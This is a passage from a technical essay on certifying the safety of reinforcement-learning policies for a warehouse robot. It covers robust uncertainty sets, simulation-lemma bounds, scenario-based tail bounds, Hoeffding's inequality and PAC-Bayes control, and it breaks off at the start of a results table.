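The operator takes a separate minimum in each state, so the result applies to the model that combines these choices. That model has to be in the set. An uncertainty set is rectangular if any combination of allowed choices in different states is also allowed, just as a rectangle contains every pairing of an allowed width with an allowed height. The stricter (s, a)-rectangular version also makes the choices independent across actions. The toy set is rectangular because p and q vary independently.

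In real environments, p and q are often linked. Suppose the robot stops more often in a busy warehouse (p = 0.7), but people are around to restart it (q = 0.6). In a quiet warehouse it rarely stops (p = 0.9), but waits longer for help (q = 0.4). If the real possibilities lie on the line between those two cases, the lowest return is 7.03 and the highest cost is 0.84, which is within the budget. The rectangular set gave a lowest return of 6.30 and a highest cost of 0.88. Its lowest return comes from combining the busy warehouse's frequent stops with the quiet warehouse's slow restarts, which no real warehouse does.

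The operator still converges on a linked set, but its answer may be too pessimistic. Grand-Clément, adapting a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors, shows that for general sets it is NP-hard to decide whether a policy's worst-case return falls below a given number, so no known algorithm finds the exact answer efficiently on every instance.

In the proof, a process moves between n points joined by one-way links and earns 1 at each visit to its starting point. There are no actions to choose. The uncertainty set contains every model that uses only the existing links and in which the probabilities of arriving at each point, like those of leaving it, add up to 1. Because of this last condition, the probabilities at one point can't be chosen independently of those at the others. The adversary lowers the return by keeping the process away from the starting point, but the condition limits the average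 time between visits to n steps, so the return can't fall below 1/(1 − γⁿ). It falls that far only if the adversary can route the process through every point exactly once before it returns. A method that always calculated the worst-case return could therefore decide whether any network has such a route, which is an NP-complete problem.

Ganguly and colleagues write that robust evaluation becomes NP-hard without rectangularity. That is true of general sets, but many useful sets are easy. A list of five known models is not usually rectangular, and the evaluator only has to evaluate the policy five times. (If the models exist only as settings of a simulator, searching for the worst setting is a different problem.)

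The worst case can also be easy to find when the environments differ in only one parameter. In *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) use a grid world where noise disrupts the agent's moves, at a level between 0 and 0.5. The level is the same in every state, so the set isn't rectangular. They argue that any policy that meets the cost limit at 0.5 meets it at every lower level, which would reduce the evaluation to a single environment. This is plausible for policies that steer around the unsafe cells. But noise could delay a policy that heads straight for an unsafe cell, and because later costs are discounted, its total cost could be lower at 0.5 than at a lower noise level. An evaluator should therefore check that the claim holds for the policy being tested.

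For a policy with memory, the worst case can depend on whether the adversary may change the environment during an episode. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent repeatedly comes to a junction where one action leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, and the two models differ in which action is rewarded. With γ = 0.9, an agent that chooses by coin flip at every visit has a return of 2.37 in either model. An agent that chooses by coin flip only on the first visit, observes the result and then sticks with the better action has a return of 4.29. If the adversary could swap the models at every visit, it could reduce the second agent's return to 0.45. An environment here stays fixed for the whole episode, so 4.29 is the right figure, and an evaluator who let the adversary choose again after every history would badly underrate the policy. For a memoryless policy and a rectangular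 set, the distinction makes no difference, because the adversary's own MDP always has a best choice that never changes.

### From a distance between models to a difference in return

Sometimes an evaluator knows only that the deployment model is close to the simulator. Let ε be the largest total variation distance between the two models' next-state distributions, over all states and actions, and let R_max be the largest absolute reward per step. In *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained*, Hossain, Basher and colleagues (2026) use the share of discounted time that the policy spends in each state to bound the difference in return between the models. Call these shares μ in one model and μ′ in the other, and let P and P′ be the policy's transition matrices in those models.

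1. The policy is in a state either because it started there or because it arrived from another state, so μ = (1 − γ)μ₀ + γPᵀμ, where μ₀ is the starting distribution. The same equation holds for μ′ and P′.
2. Subtracting one equation from the other gives μ′ − μ = γP′ᵀ(μ′ − μ) + γ(P′ − P)ᵀμ.
3. Add up the absolute values over all states and call the total on the left Δ. The first term on the right contributes at most γΔ, because a transition moves probability around without creating any. The second contributes at most 2γε, because the absolute differences between two distributions add up to twice their total variation distance. So Δ ≤ γΔ + 2γε, and therefore Δ ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ).
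4. The return is the average reward under these shares, divided by 1 − γ. Multiplying Δ by R_max/(1 − γ) gives

|J_r(π, e) − J_r(π, e′)| ≤ 2γR_max ε/(1 − γ)².

Nothing in the derivation depends on the signal being a reward. If C_max is the largest cost per step, then

|J_c(π, e) − J_c(π, e′)| ≤ 2γC_max ε/(1 − γ)².

The same bound covers the difference in violation, which is never larger than the difference in cost.

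Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.01. At γ = 0.9, the bound is 1.8, and the highest possible return is 10. At γ = 0.99, the bound is 198, but no two returns can differ by more than 100, so the bound is useless.

Part of the problem is a loose derivation. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, start from the standard version for rewards between 0 and 1, which is half as large and gives 0.9 and 99. They point out that it still lets the two models drift apart by another ε at every step, until they disagree about more than 100% of the probability. In fact, after t steps the two state distributions still share at least (1 − ε)ᵗ of their probability. Using this, they prove that for models with the same rewards the difference is at most

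1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

This gives 0.83 at γ = 0.9 and 49.7 at γ = 0.99. To bound the return gap over a whole set, the evaluator needs the distance between any two members. Two environments that are each within 0.01 of the simulator can be 0.02 apart, which raises the figure at γ = 0.9 to 1.53.

No better bound is possible from ε alone, because Lobel and Parr construct a pair of models that attains it. In one model, the agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. In the other, it has a 1% chance at each step of moving permanently to a second state that gives no reward. If the first state instead has a cost of 0 per step and the second a cost of 1, a robot that never has an unsafe moment in the simulator could have an expected cost of 49.7 in deployment, even though no transition probability differs by more than 0.01. With a budget of 25, no safety margin in the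 simulator would be enough to guarantee that the robot stays within budget in deployment.

I expect such a bound to be most useful for short tasks. Even for the toy robot, where ε is 0.1, the first bound is 18 and Lobel and Parr's is 4.74, while the largest difference from the nominal return is 1.23. Evaluating the policy directly over the set uses far more information than ε contains.

The bound also assumes that rewards, costs and starting states are the same in every environment. Ni and Kamgarpour use a distance that accounts for differences in all three. If the costs two sites record differ by up to 0.01 per step, this can add up to 0.01/(1 − γ) to the difference in total cost, or 1 at γ = 0.99.

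### Objections

Critics object that the verdict depends on a set someone has to choose by hand, though the choice is at least open to inspection. The evaluator can also report the largest radius at which the policy still meets the budget, instead of settling on one set. For the toy robot, this radius is about 0.078, and a warehouse manager can ask whether real sites are likely to differ from the simulator by more than that.

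Another reply is to build the set from data. If a procedure produces a set that contains the true model with 95% probability, then with at least that probability the true return is no lower than the worst-case return. Grand-Clément sets a version of this as an exercise. The same 95% also covers the bound on cost, because both bounds hold whenever the true model is in the set. But the 95% has to apply to the whole model at once, so a problem with thousands of states needs a wide margin of error in each state. The data must also come from the environment where the robot will work, so logs from Warehouse A can't establish that a set contains the model of Warehouse F.

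The complaint that the worst member may be implausible is harder to answer. The imaginary warehouse with frequent stops and slow restarts is a small example. In a large rectangular set, the adversary can make everything go wrong in every state at once. Some sets are designed to limit this. Grand-Clément covers one called "lightning does not strike twice", which restricts how many states can depart from the nominal model. A list of real sites avoids the problem but leaves out sites nobody has visited.

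An oversized set can only make the test too strict. A policy that meets the budget throughout the set also meets it in every realistic member. A failure is inconclusive, because it may occur only in unrealistic members. With a budget of 0.85, for example, the toy robot fails over the rectangular set but passes over the linked one. Before rejecting a policy, the evaluator should therefore check whether the model in which it failed could exist.

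Finally, worst-case results can be very conservative. If the set includes one flooded warehouse where no robot can earn any reward, every policy has a worst-case return of zero, and the measure no longer distinguishes good policies from bad ones. In Ni and Kamgarpour's grid world, the best route is a short cut between the unsafe cells at low noise and a longer path around the edge at high noise. A policy chosen for the highest noise level takes the longer path at every noise level. They use this policy only as a safe starting point, which their algorithm then improves in the actual environment, but a company that deploys a fixed policy can't improve it this way.

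Worst-case regret would deal with the flooded warehouse, since every policy has zero regret there, but *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that minimising it is NP-hard even for (s, a)-rectangular sets. A simpler response is to apply the worst case to cost alone, as Mankowitz and colleagues allow, and judge return by some less severe measure. This seems right for the warehouse robot, because good days elsewhere can make up for the commercial loss from a slow day in one building, but not for injuries.

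### Policies offered as worst-case feasible

A policy is worst-case feasible if its highest cost over the set is within the budget. Developers often train for this by maximising the worst-case return minus λ times the excess of worst-case cost over the budget, adjusting the weight λ during training. Strong duality justifies this approach in an ordinary constrained MDP. If some policy keeps its cost strictly below the budget, the weighted problem at the right λ has the same best value as the constrained one.

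In the robust version the two values can differ, as in the earlier two-state example from *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*. The agent there earns 1 per step in the first state but must visit the second state often enough. It chooses only how often to try to leave the first state, and each attempt succeeds with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. Return is lowest when that probability is 0.75, while the constraint is hardest to meet when it is 0.25.

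The paper's worked figures use a discount factor of 0.5 and require at least 1 discounted visit, but the most that any policy can guarantee is 0.22. If the requirement is lowered to 0.1, the example works, and the paper's formulas give a best return of 1.727 for the constrained problem and 1.755 for the weighted one. That difference is small. The more serious problem is that two policies tie for the highest score at the best weight, and neither solves the constrained problem. One never tries to leave and makes no visits. The other always tries to leave, makes more visits than it needs to and has a return of only 1.45. The policy that does solve the constrained problem tries to leave about 42% of the time, and it scores lower than both. A developer who picked the right weight and optimised perfectly could therefore still end up with the policy that makes no visits, which violates the constraint.

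Choosing one of the two extreme policies at random at the start of each episode, with a 45% chance of choosing the one that always tries, would meet the requirement and earn 1.755. So a claim about the average of several policies from training may be correct without applying to the single policy the company installs.

Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) explain in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* why the usual proof of strong duality fails. In one environment, return and weighted cost add up to a single total, to which the standard theory applies. With two adversaries, the return and the cost come from different models, so no single environment produces that total.

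*Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens and Nitanda, 2025) instead uses a single adversary, which picks the model with the worst weighted sum of return and cost. It treats strong duality as following from an assumption that the constraints leave some slack. The counterexample has two adversaries, so it doesn't directly contradict this claim. But a single adversary can miss the model with the highest cost. For the toy robot, with any weight below 10, it would pick the model with the lowest return, where the cost is 0.63, not the one where the cost is 0.88.

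Kitamura and colleagues originally claimed that their algorithm was guaranteed to find a near-optimal policy, but an erratum now withdraws that result and reports that finding such a policy is NP-hard even for (s, a)-rectangular sets. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) proves that even deciding whether a feasible policy exists can be NP-hard for these sets.

None of this affects the evaluation of a finished policy. Over a rectangular set, the evaluator computes the worst-case return and the worst-case cost separately, without weights or duality, and the worst-case cost shows whether the policy is feasible. An evaluator who receives a policy labelled "worst-case feasible" should therefore ask for the uncertainty set and recompute the highest cost, whatever the training method was supposed to guarantee.

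## Second view: bound the tail of a distribution of environments

A declared set can leave out sites nobody thought of, and its worst member may be implausible or too hard to find. Supporters of the tail view therefore treat environments as draws from a distribution instead of looking for the worst one. They run the policy in a random sample of environments and bound the probability that it does worse in a new environment than in any of the sampled ones. If the robot's lowest return over 59 randomly chosen customer sites is 60, the company can be 95% confident that at most 5% of its sites would have a lower return. The bound doesn't limit how low the return could be at those sites.

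To make the reasoning easier to follow, we assume for the figures below that the evaluator knows the exact return and cost at each tested site, unless a source's method does not need this assumption.

### The basic bound

Rank every environment in the distribution by the policy's return, and call the lowest fraction ε "bad". One random draw misses the bad environments with probability 1 − ε, and N independent draws all miss them with probability (1 − ε)^N. If even one draw is bad, the lowest return in the sample comes from a bad environment, and at most ε of the distribution lies below it. So the chance that more than ε of the distribution lies below the lowest return seen is at most

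(1 − ε)^N.

To keep this chance below some β, the evaluator needs

N ≥ ln(1/β) / ln(1/(1 − ε)).

With ε and β both 5%, 58 environments leave a chance of 5.1% and 59 leave 4.8%, so 59 are needed. The same argument works for the highest cost.

Coverage, 1 − ε, is the share of new environments that fall inside the bound. Confidence, 1 − β, is the probability that the bound achieves that coverage, given that the sample might happen to miss the bad environments. N grows only logarithmically as β shrinks. At 95% coverage, cutting β from 5% to one in a million raises N from 59 to 270. Raising coverage from 95% to 99% with β held at 5% raises N from 59 to 299.

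Five warehouses are too few to bound the tail tightly. Even if the company had picked A to E at random, it could say with 95% confidence only that at most 45% of its sites would have returns below E's 60.

The formula requires independent draws from the distribution the robot will face, and a policy fixed before the draws. It doesn't involve the number of states, the complexity of the robot or the shape of the distribution.

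An evaluator can also use the formula as a pass-or-fail test, approving the robot if it stays within budget at all 59 sites. A robot that goes over budget at more than 5% of sites passes less than 5% of the time. But a robot that goes over budget at only 1% of sites, well within the 5% standard, still fails 45% of the time.

### From robust control to the scenario approach

The formula is a special case of a statistical result that Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, date to 1945. Control engineers took it up in the 1990s to check whether a controller would keep working when physical parameters differed from their design values. The exact worst case is often NP-hard to compute, as with general uncertainty sets, so Tempo, Bai and Dabbene (1997), in *Probabilistic robustness analysis*, drew the parameters at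 random and derived how many draws were enough. Chen and Zhou (2008, first submitted in 1997), in *Order Statistics and Probabilistic Robust Control*, credit the one-extreme formula to Tempo, Bai and Dabbene and, independently, to Khargonekar and Tikku, and show that no smaller number of draws is enough if the distribution is continuous. If many environments share the same value, as when most sites have zero violation, the guarantee still holds but may be conservative.

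The scenario approach extends the idea to optimisation. A designer wants the best solution that satisfies a constraint for every possible environment, and there may be infinitely many. The designer samples N environments, solves the problem with only those N constraints, and bounds the probability that the solution violates the constraint for a new environment. Finding the lowest return is a simple case, where the designer chooses the largest number L such that every sampled return is at least L. Marco Campi and Simone Garatti proved the standard bound for convex problems in 2008. The method is still widely used, and *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) lists statistical guarantees of this type as one of three main kinds in the field.

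In *A New Simulation Metric to Determine Safe Environments and Controllers*, Ghosh, Bansal and colleagues (2019) used this approach to measure the gap between a model and a real system. They sampled environments, ran a suitable controller in both the model and the system, and used the largest distance between the two trajectories as a safety margin. In a small example, the margin was 0.43, which shrank the target's radius from 0.5 to 0.07. When they counted a distance only if the real system missed its target, the margin was zero. The violation gap similarly ignores cost differences below the budget.

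Their sample-size formula, N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1), is easy to use but requires more environments than necessary. For 99% coverage and a β of one in a million, it gave them 2,964 environments, while the basic formula gives 1,375.

### Counting the extremes

The return gap depends on estimates of the lowest and highest returns, and either estimate could be less extreme than the true value. The effect is easier to see if each return is replaced by its rank in the distribution, a number between 0 and 1. If the distribution is continuous, the ranks of N random environments are uniform and divide the interval from 0 to 1 into N + 1 pieces. The lengths of these pieces all have the same distribution, and the total length of two pieces has the same distribution whichever two are chosen.

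The range between the lowest and highest return leaves out the bottom piece and the top piece. Their total exceeds ε exactly as often as the total of the two lowest pieces does, and that happens when at most one environment has a rank below ε. The probability is

(1 − ε)^N + Nε(1 − ε)^(N−1),

which is the formula Chen and Zhou give for a range. For k estimated extremes, the condition becomes

Σ C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β, summed from i = 0 to k − 1,

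where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i environments from N.

The same condition covers return and cost together. If each environment is a point with return on one axis and cost on the other, the smallest box around the sample has four sides, so k is 4. One way to justify this is to cut off the region below the lowest return, set that environment aside, cut off the region above the highest remaining return, set that environment aside too, and then do the same for cost. Each cut removes a share of the distribution that behaves like one more piece of the line. The box left after the four cuts lies inside the original box, so the original covers at least as much of the distribution.

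| Quantity bounded | Extremes | Environments for 95% coverage | Environments for 99% coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest return, or highest cost | 1 | 59 | 299 |
| Return gap, or lowest return with highest cost | 2 | 93 | 473 |
| Full ranges of return and cost | 4 | 153 | 773 |

All the figures are for 95% confidence.

For some gaps, the evaluator has to estimate only one extreme. Violation can't be negative, so its lower limit is known and only its largest value has to be estimated. The difference from a fixed reference, such as the simulator, is a single number at each site, so its maximum is also one extreme. An evaluator who sets thresholds in advance, say a return of at least 60 and a cost of at most 25, can count each site as a pass or a fail. Then 59 sites are enough for both requirements if all of them pass, while estimating the lowest return and highest cost from the sample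 takes 93 sites.

The guarantee for a return gap covers 95% of single sites, not 95% of pairs. Two new sites both fall inside the range with a probability of at least 0.95², or about 90%, so up to about 10% of pairs could differ by more than the measured gap.

A measured gap also tends to grow with the number of environments. If returns followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, the average gap would be about 23 with five environments and 50 with a hundred. The same policy would look more consistent when tested in five environments than in a hundred, so gaps are comparable only between samples of the same size.

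### Discarding outliers

A single odd site can determine the lowest return. With a larger sample, the evaluator can discard that result and report the second-lowest return instead. Karg, Alamo and Lucia (2021), in *Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers*, use the same binomial sum, with k equal to one more than the number of discarded results. At 95% coverage, 93 sites allow one discard and 153 allow three. The evaluator has to fix the number of discards before seeing the results, because otherwise they may be tempted to keep discarding until the reported return looks good.

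Discards make good policies more likely to pass the test. The robot that goes over budget at 1% of sites passes the 59-site test only 55% of the time. If the company tests 153 sites and accepts up to three failures, that robot passes 93% of the time, and a robot that goes over budget at more than 5% of sites still passes less than 5% of the time.

Chen and Zhou overstate how many samples an evaluator can discard. In an example with 8,000 samples, they drop the 100 highest values and report 99.95% confidence that at most 0.1% of the distribution lies above the highest remaining value. But those 100 values are 1.25% of the sample, so the share of the distribution above that value is probably close to 1.25%, and by their own theorem the confidence is practically zero. For 95% confidence in the 0.1% bound, an evaluator with 8,000 samples can discard at most three.

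### Quantiles and tail averages

The basic bound also bounds a quantile. Vincent and colleagues define the value at risk at level τ as the smallest y such that the cost is at most y with probability at least τ. With 59 environments, the highest observed cost is an upper bound on the value at risk at the 95% level, with 95% confidence. With more environments, the evaluator can use a lower-ranked cost, just as with discards. Quantiles also provide a gap that doesn't grow with the number of environments sampled, such as the difference between the 5th and 95th percentiles of return.

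A quantile doesn't measure how bad the results beyond it are. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average over the worst 1 − τ of the distribution. The five warehouses' costs, in order, are 12, 20, 22, 24 and 31. If these warehouses were the whole distribution, with equal weights, the value at risk at 80% would be 24, within the budget of 25, but the CVaR at 80% would be 31, which exceeds the budget. If the cost in Warehouse D rose from 31 to 310, the value at risk would still be 24, while the CVaR would be 310.

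CVaR is the better measure for safety, but a sample provides much less information about it. Vincent and colleagues point out that no sample can bound CVaR unless the evaluator already knows something about the tail, such as an upper limit on the cost. Otherwise, a tiny share of environments missing from the sample could have a cost high enough to push CVaR above any proposed bound.

Their CVaR bound combines the highest observed costs with the cap. The weight on the cap is

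√(ln(1/β)/(2N)) / (1 − τ).

At τ = 95% and 95% confidence, this weight is below 1 only with at least 600 environments, and reducing it to one half takes 2,397. Suppose the cost at a site can't exceed 500 and none of the 2,397 tested sites had a cost above 20. The bound is then half of 500 plus half of 20, or 260, which is more than ten times the budget.

The basic formula does much better here. With 95% confidence, at most 0.125% of sites have a cost above 20. Even if all of those had a cost of 500 and the rest of the worst 5% had a cost of 20, the CVaR would be only 32. The quantile needs only 59 sites, but lowering this CVaR bound to 25 would take 5,751, which is feasible in a simulator but not in real warehouses.

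In tests on simulated robots with 100 runs per bound, Vincent and colleagues also found that their bounds on averages and CVaR were somewhat loose, while those on quantiles and failure probabilities were quite tight. Each run is a single episode that starts from a random state, so their quantiles describe individual episodes rather than expected costs at different sites. A robot could meet such a bound even if it failed in most episodes at a few rare sites.

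### Environments known only through trajectories

In practice, the evaluator does not know the exact return at a site. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, address the case where both the distribution of environments and the transition probabilities in each environment drawn from it are unknown. Their main example is a drone whose flight depends on the wind. Each day's weather is a new environment, and the drone learns about it only by flying.

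The method has four steps:

1. Draw a set of environments and split it in two. Use one half to train the policy and the other half only to verify it.
2. In each verification environment, record many trajectories and count how often each action in each state leads to each next state. Turn the counts into intervals that contain all the true transition probabilities with confidence 1 − γ.
3. Compute the policy's worst performance over all models inside the intervals. This uses the worst-case evaluation for uncertainty sets described earlier, and it gives a lower bound on the true performance in that environment.
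4. Report the lowest of these lower bounds, with a limit on the probability that a new environment falls below it.

So the method takes the worst case within each environment and bounds the tail across environments.

The last step has to account for lower bounds that may be wrong. Schnitzer and colleagues set γ to 0.01% and use 300 verification environments for most of their benchmarks, so the chance that at least one of the 300 bounds is wrong could be about 3%, more than the 1% total error they allow. They therefore let a few of the bounds be wrong and treat those environments as if they had been discarded. They don't need to know which ones, because the lowest of all 300 bounds can't be higher than the lowest of the correct ones. Allowing for wrong bounds slightly raises the limit on the risk.

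For the drone, performance is the probability of reaching the target without hitting an obstacle. The policy's true minimum over the 300 environments was 0.711, and the method certified 0.71. It also certified, with 99% confidence, that performance would fall below 0.71 in at most 2.7% of new environments. If the 300 values had been known exactly, the basic formula would have given 1.5%, so uncertainty in those values raised the bound by about one percentage point.

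The drone did worse than 0.71 in only 0.3% of 1,000 fresh environments. By symmetry, each of 301 random environments is equally likely to be the worst, so a new one should be worse than the first 300 about 0.3% of the time on average. The bound of 2.7% is higher because it also has to hold for unlucky samples. Discarding the five worst environments raised the bound to 5.2% and the measured figure to 2.3%.

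The number of environments this method needs doesn't depend on the size of the model, but the number of trajectories does. The drone model has 4,096 states and 86,912 transitions, and the intervals for all the unknown transitions must be correct simultaneously. The experiments used up to a million trajectories per environment. A company with a physical robot couldn't collect that many, but Schnitzer and colleagues note that steps 2 and 3 can use any other method that produces a lower bound with a known confidence.

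### Reusing test environments

The basic bound assumes that the policy is fixed before anyone draws the test environments. Which environments are "bad" depends on the policy, so if engineers choose the policy after seeing the test results, the draws are no longer independent of the bad set and the calculation is no longer valid. In an extreme case, they could correct the robot's behaviour separately at each of the 59 test sites until it passed everywhere, and those passes would provide no evidence about how it would perform at a 60th site.

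Picking the best of several policies causes a milder version of the problem. Vincent and colleagues imagine 100 identical policies, each tested on its own random sample. The policy with the best bound only had a lucky sample, so its bound is more likely than the others to be wrong. If each bound holds with 95% confidence, confidence in the best of ten can fall to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and confidence in the best of 100 can fall below 1%.

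The remedy requires few extra environments if the list of candidates is fixed in advance. Karg and colleagues test M controllers on one shared set of environments and divide β by M. The chance that any particular bound is wrong is then at most β/M, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most β. For one extreme at 95% coverage and 95% confidence, ten candidates need 104 environments and a hundred need 149.

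Retraining is different because it could produce any policy the network can represent, not just one from a short list. For a network with a million 32-bit parameters, the same formula would require more than 400 million environments to cover every possible policy. Drawing a new set of environments is far easier.

*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) builds this into training. The method trains a policy on a set of scenarios, each consisting of a starting state and a sequence of disturbances, and then tests it on new random scenarios. A scenario counts as a failure if the return is below a preset level or the policy breaks any constraint. The method adds any failures to the training set, retrains the policy, and restarts verification. The guarantee applies only to the final policy.

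They used an ε and β of 1%, for which the basic formula requires 459 scenarios without a failure. On a simulated pole-balancing cart and a simulated quadrotor, their policies passed the test on regions of starting states 6 and 224 times as large as those a conventional mathematical analysis could certify. All four policies trained with standard reinforcement learning methods, or variants of those methods, failed. On the smaller cart region, they broke constraints in 2.6% to 13.7% of scenarios, even though their training returns had levelled off at similar values.

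Even with fresh scenarios, each round of verification has a chance of passing a bad policy, and these chances add up when developers keep trying until something passes. With a β of 1% per round, 20 rounds with policies that only just miss the standard would let at least one through about 18% of the time. To keep the total chance within β, a developer can allow an error probability of β/(t(t + 1)) in round t, since these never sum to more than β. The tenth round would then need 926 scenarios instead of 459, which is still easy to run in a simulator.

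### The choice of distribution

In robust control, the engineer usually chooses the distribution, and the result depends on that choice. Bai, Tempo and Fu use two worst-case criteria to argue for the uniform distribution in *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*. For a deployed robot, though, the right distribution is an empirical matter. If the company draws floor friction uniformly between 0.4 and 0.8, only 5% of its tests have a value below 0.42. If 20% of real sites have floors that slick, a robot could pass the test and still go over budget at a fifth of its sites.

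Vincent and colleagues show how to allow for a limited mismatch between simulation and reality. Let α be the largest amount by which the simulated probability of staying at or below any given cost exceeds the real probability. To bound the real 95% quantile, the evaluator bounds the simulated quantile at 95% + α. With an α of 3%, this takes 149 environments instead of 59. With an α of 5% or more, no number of environments is enough. The evaluator can't get α from the simulated tests, so it has to come from another source.

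### Harm in the remaining 5%

The most serious objection to the tail view is that all the harm may lie in the part of the distribution that the bound leaves out. Suppose the company has 400 customer sites, and its robot injures workers only at the four with glass partitions that its camera can't see. A random sample of 59 sites misses all four about 53% of the time. The company then reports 95% coverage with no injuries in the sample, which is correct but doesn't protect the workers at those four sites.

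Raising coverage is practical only up to a point, because the number of test environments grows in proportion to 1/ε. Coverage of 99.9% takes 2,995 environments, and leaving out only one environment in 100,000 takes almost 300,000. CVaR accounts for the size of the harm, but it needs an upper limit on that harm and thousands of test environments.

Defenders can fairly reply that the worst-case view would also miss the glass partitions if nobody thought to put them in the declared set. A random sample's main advantage over a list is that it can turn up hazards nobody anticipated. The company can use both methods, testing every known hazard, including all its slick floors, and taking a random sample to look for unknown ones. 95% coverage is probably good enough for lost deliveries, but I don't think it is for injuries unless other evidence limits what can happen at the remaining sites.

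The company should also decide whether the 5% is a share of sites or of workers. If it draws sites with equal probability, the uncovered 5% could be its largest warehouses and contain a third of its workers. If it instead draws each site with probability proportional to its number of workers, it can say with 95% confidence that at most 5% of workers are at a site with a higher cost than any it tested.

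## Third view: estimate the average and check it on new environments

A site that makes up 1% of the distribution can determine the worst case, and a sample may easily miss it. The same site can move the average by at most 1% of the range of possible results. Supporters of the third view therefore estimate the policy's average return and average cost over the distribution. They worry that the policy may perform worse in new environments than in the ones used for training, because training can tailor it to those environments.

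For training environments e₁ to e_N, the held-out gaps in return and cost are

H_r(π) = (1/N) Σ J_r(π, eᵢ) − E[J_r(π, e)],

H_c(π) = E[J_c(π, e)] − (1/N) Σ J_c(π, eᵢ),

where E averages over the whole distribution. Each is positive when the policy does worse on new environments. Nobody can observe E directly, so the evaluator uses the average over fresh environments that played no part in training. Suppose the company trained its robot in 20 other warehouses, where its return averaged 86 and its cost 19, and warehouses A to E are new to it. The averages there are 81.4 and 21.8, so the measured held-out gaps are 4.6 and 2.8.

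The new environments have to come from the same distribution as the training ones, or the gap will also include the effect of the change in distribution. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has constrained tasks with and without such a change. In the tasks without one, the researchers hold out some target speeds from a grid between 0.5 and 1.0 in steps of 0.05. The grid has only 11 values, so the agent has usually trained on a speed close to the held-out one. In the tasks with a change, the agent trains with obstacles and goals near the centre and is then tested on a different layout. Only the held-out speed tasks measure the held-out gap as defined here.

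### Hoeffding's inequality

Suppose every result lies between 0 and 1, and the policy was fixed before anyone drew the N environments. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the measured average is too high by t or more to

exp(−2Nt²).

The proof takes three steps. Let S be the sum of the N errors, each being a result minus its expectation.

1. For any s > 0, S is at least Nt exactly when exp(sS) is at least exp(sNt). By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most E[exp(sS)] / exp(sNt).
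2. The draws are independent, so E[exp(sS)] is a product of N factors. Each factor is at most exp(s²/8), because each result lies in an interval of length 1.
3. The probability is therefore at most exp(Ns²/8 − sNt). This is smallest at s = 4t, where it equals exp(−2Nt²).

To keep the probability below β, the evaluator needs N ≥ ln(1/β)/(2t²). An error of 0.05 at 95% confidence requires 600 environments. Halving the error roughly quadruples the number, to 2,397, and an error of 0.01 requires 14,979. The two-sided version in MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* doubles the probability, which raises the requirement from 600 environments to 738. Those 738 are also enough for both a lower bound on average return and an upper bound on average cost.

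These numbers hold whatever the shape of the distribution, but that generality requires testing more environments. If returns had a standard deviation of 0.1, the usual normal approximation would give about 11 environments instead of 600, although it isn't a guarantee.

The error is also a fraction of the range of possible results, so a wide range can make it too large to be useful. If a site can have up to 500 near misses per shift, an error of 0.05 means 25 near misses, which is the robot's entire budget. Reducing the error to one near miss would take about 374,000 sites. The average is easy to estimate only if the possible results don't extend far beyond the typical ones.

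### Why the training environments can't serve as the test

Like the tail bounds, Hoeffding's inequality fails if the developer chose the policy by looking at its results in the sampled environments. Suppose a developer tries 50 policies in 100 environments and keeps the one with the fewest failures. Suppose also that each policy would fail in 10% of new environments and that their results are independent. The chosen policy will have failed in only about 4 of the 100 environments on average, so selection alone produces a held-out gap of about 6 percentage points. Training a neural network searches through far more than 50 policies.

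The simple remedy is to set some environments aside for testing. That leaves fewer for training, which matters when environments are scarce. PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") offers a guarantee that uses only the training environments.

### PAC-Bayes control

Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, apply the theory to robots. The developer first chooses a prior P₀, a probability distribution over policies, without looking at the training environments. After running policies in N environments, the developer chooses a second distribution over policies, the posterior P. It can be any distribution at all, and need not come from Bayes' rule. With probability at least 1 − β,

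average cost in new environments ≤ average cost in training + √[ (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/β)) / (2N) ].

Both averages are also taken over policies drawn from P. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P‖P₀) measures how far the posterior P has moved from the prior P₀. For a finite list of policies, it is the sum of P(π) ln(P(π)/P₀(π)) over the list.

If the prior gives 50 policies equal weight and the posterior puts all its weight on one, the divergence is ln 50, or 3.9. With 1,000 environments and 99% confidence, the complexity term is then 0.080, compared with 0.066 if the posterior stays equal to the prior. If the chosen policy had half the prior's weight, the divergence would be only ln 2, or 0.7. The complexity term grows with how far the posterior moves from the prior, so it can stay small when the number of possible policies is infinite. This is why the method can give useful guarantees even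 for neural networks.

The theorem assumes that the training environments are independent draws from the distribution the robot will face, though nobody has to know what that distribution is. The cost must lie between 0 and 1, and the developer must be able to compute it for any policy in every training environment, usually in a simulator.

In the first experiment, a simulated wheeled robot with a depth sensor drove among 20 to 40 randomly placed cylinders. The cost was 1 if the robot hit something and 0 otherwise. Majumdar and colleagues chose a posterior over 50 simple steering rules and estimated its true cost from 100,000 new environments. They computed the final guarantee from a tighter form of the bound. They don't list the training costs, but one can solve that form for the highest training cost compatible with each guarantee.

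| Training environments | Training cost, at most | Cost in new environments | Guarantee (99% confidence) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
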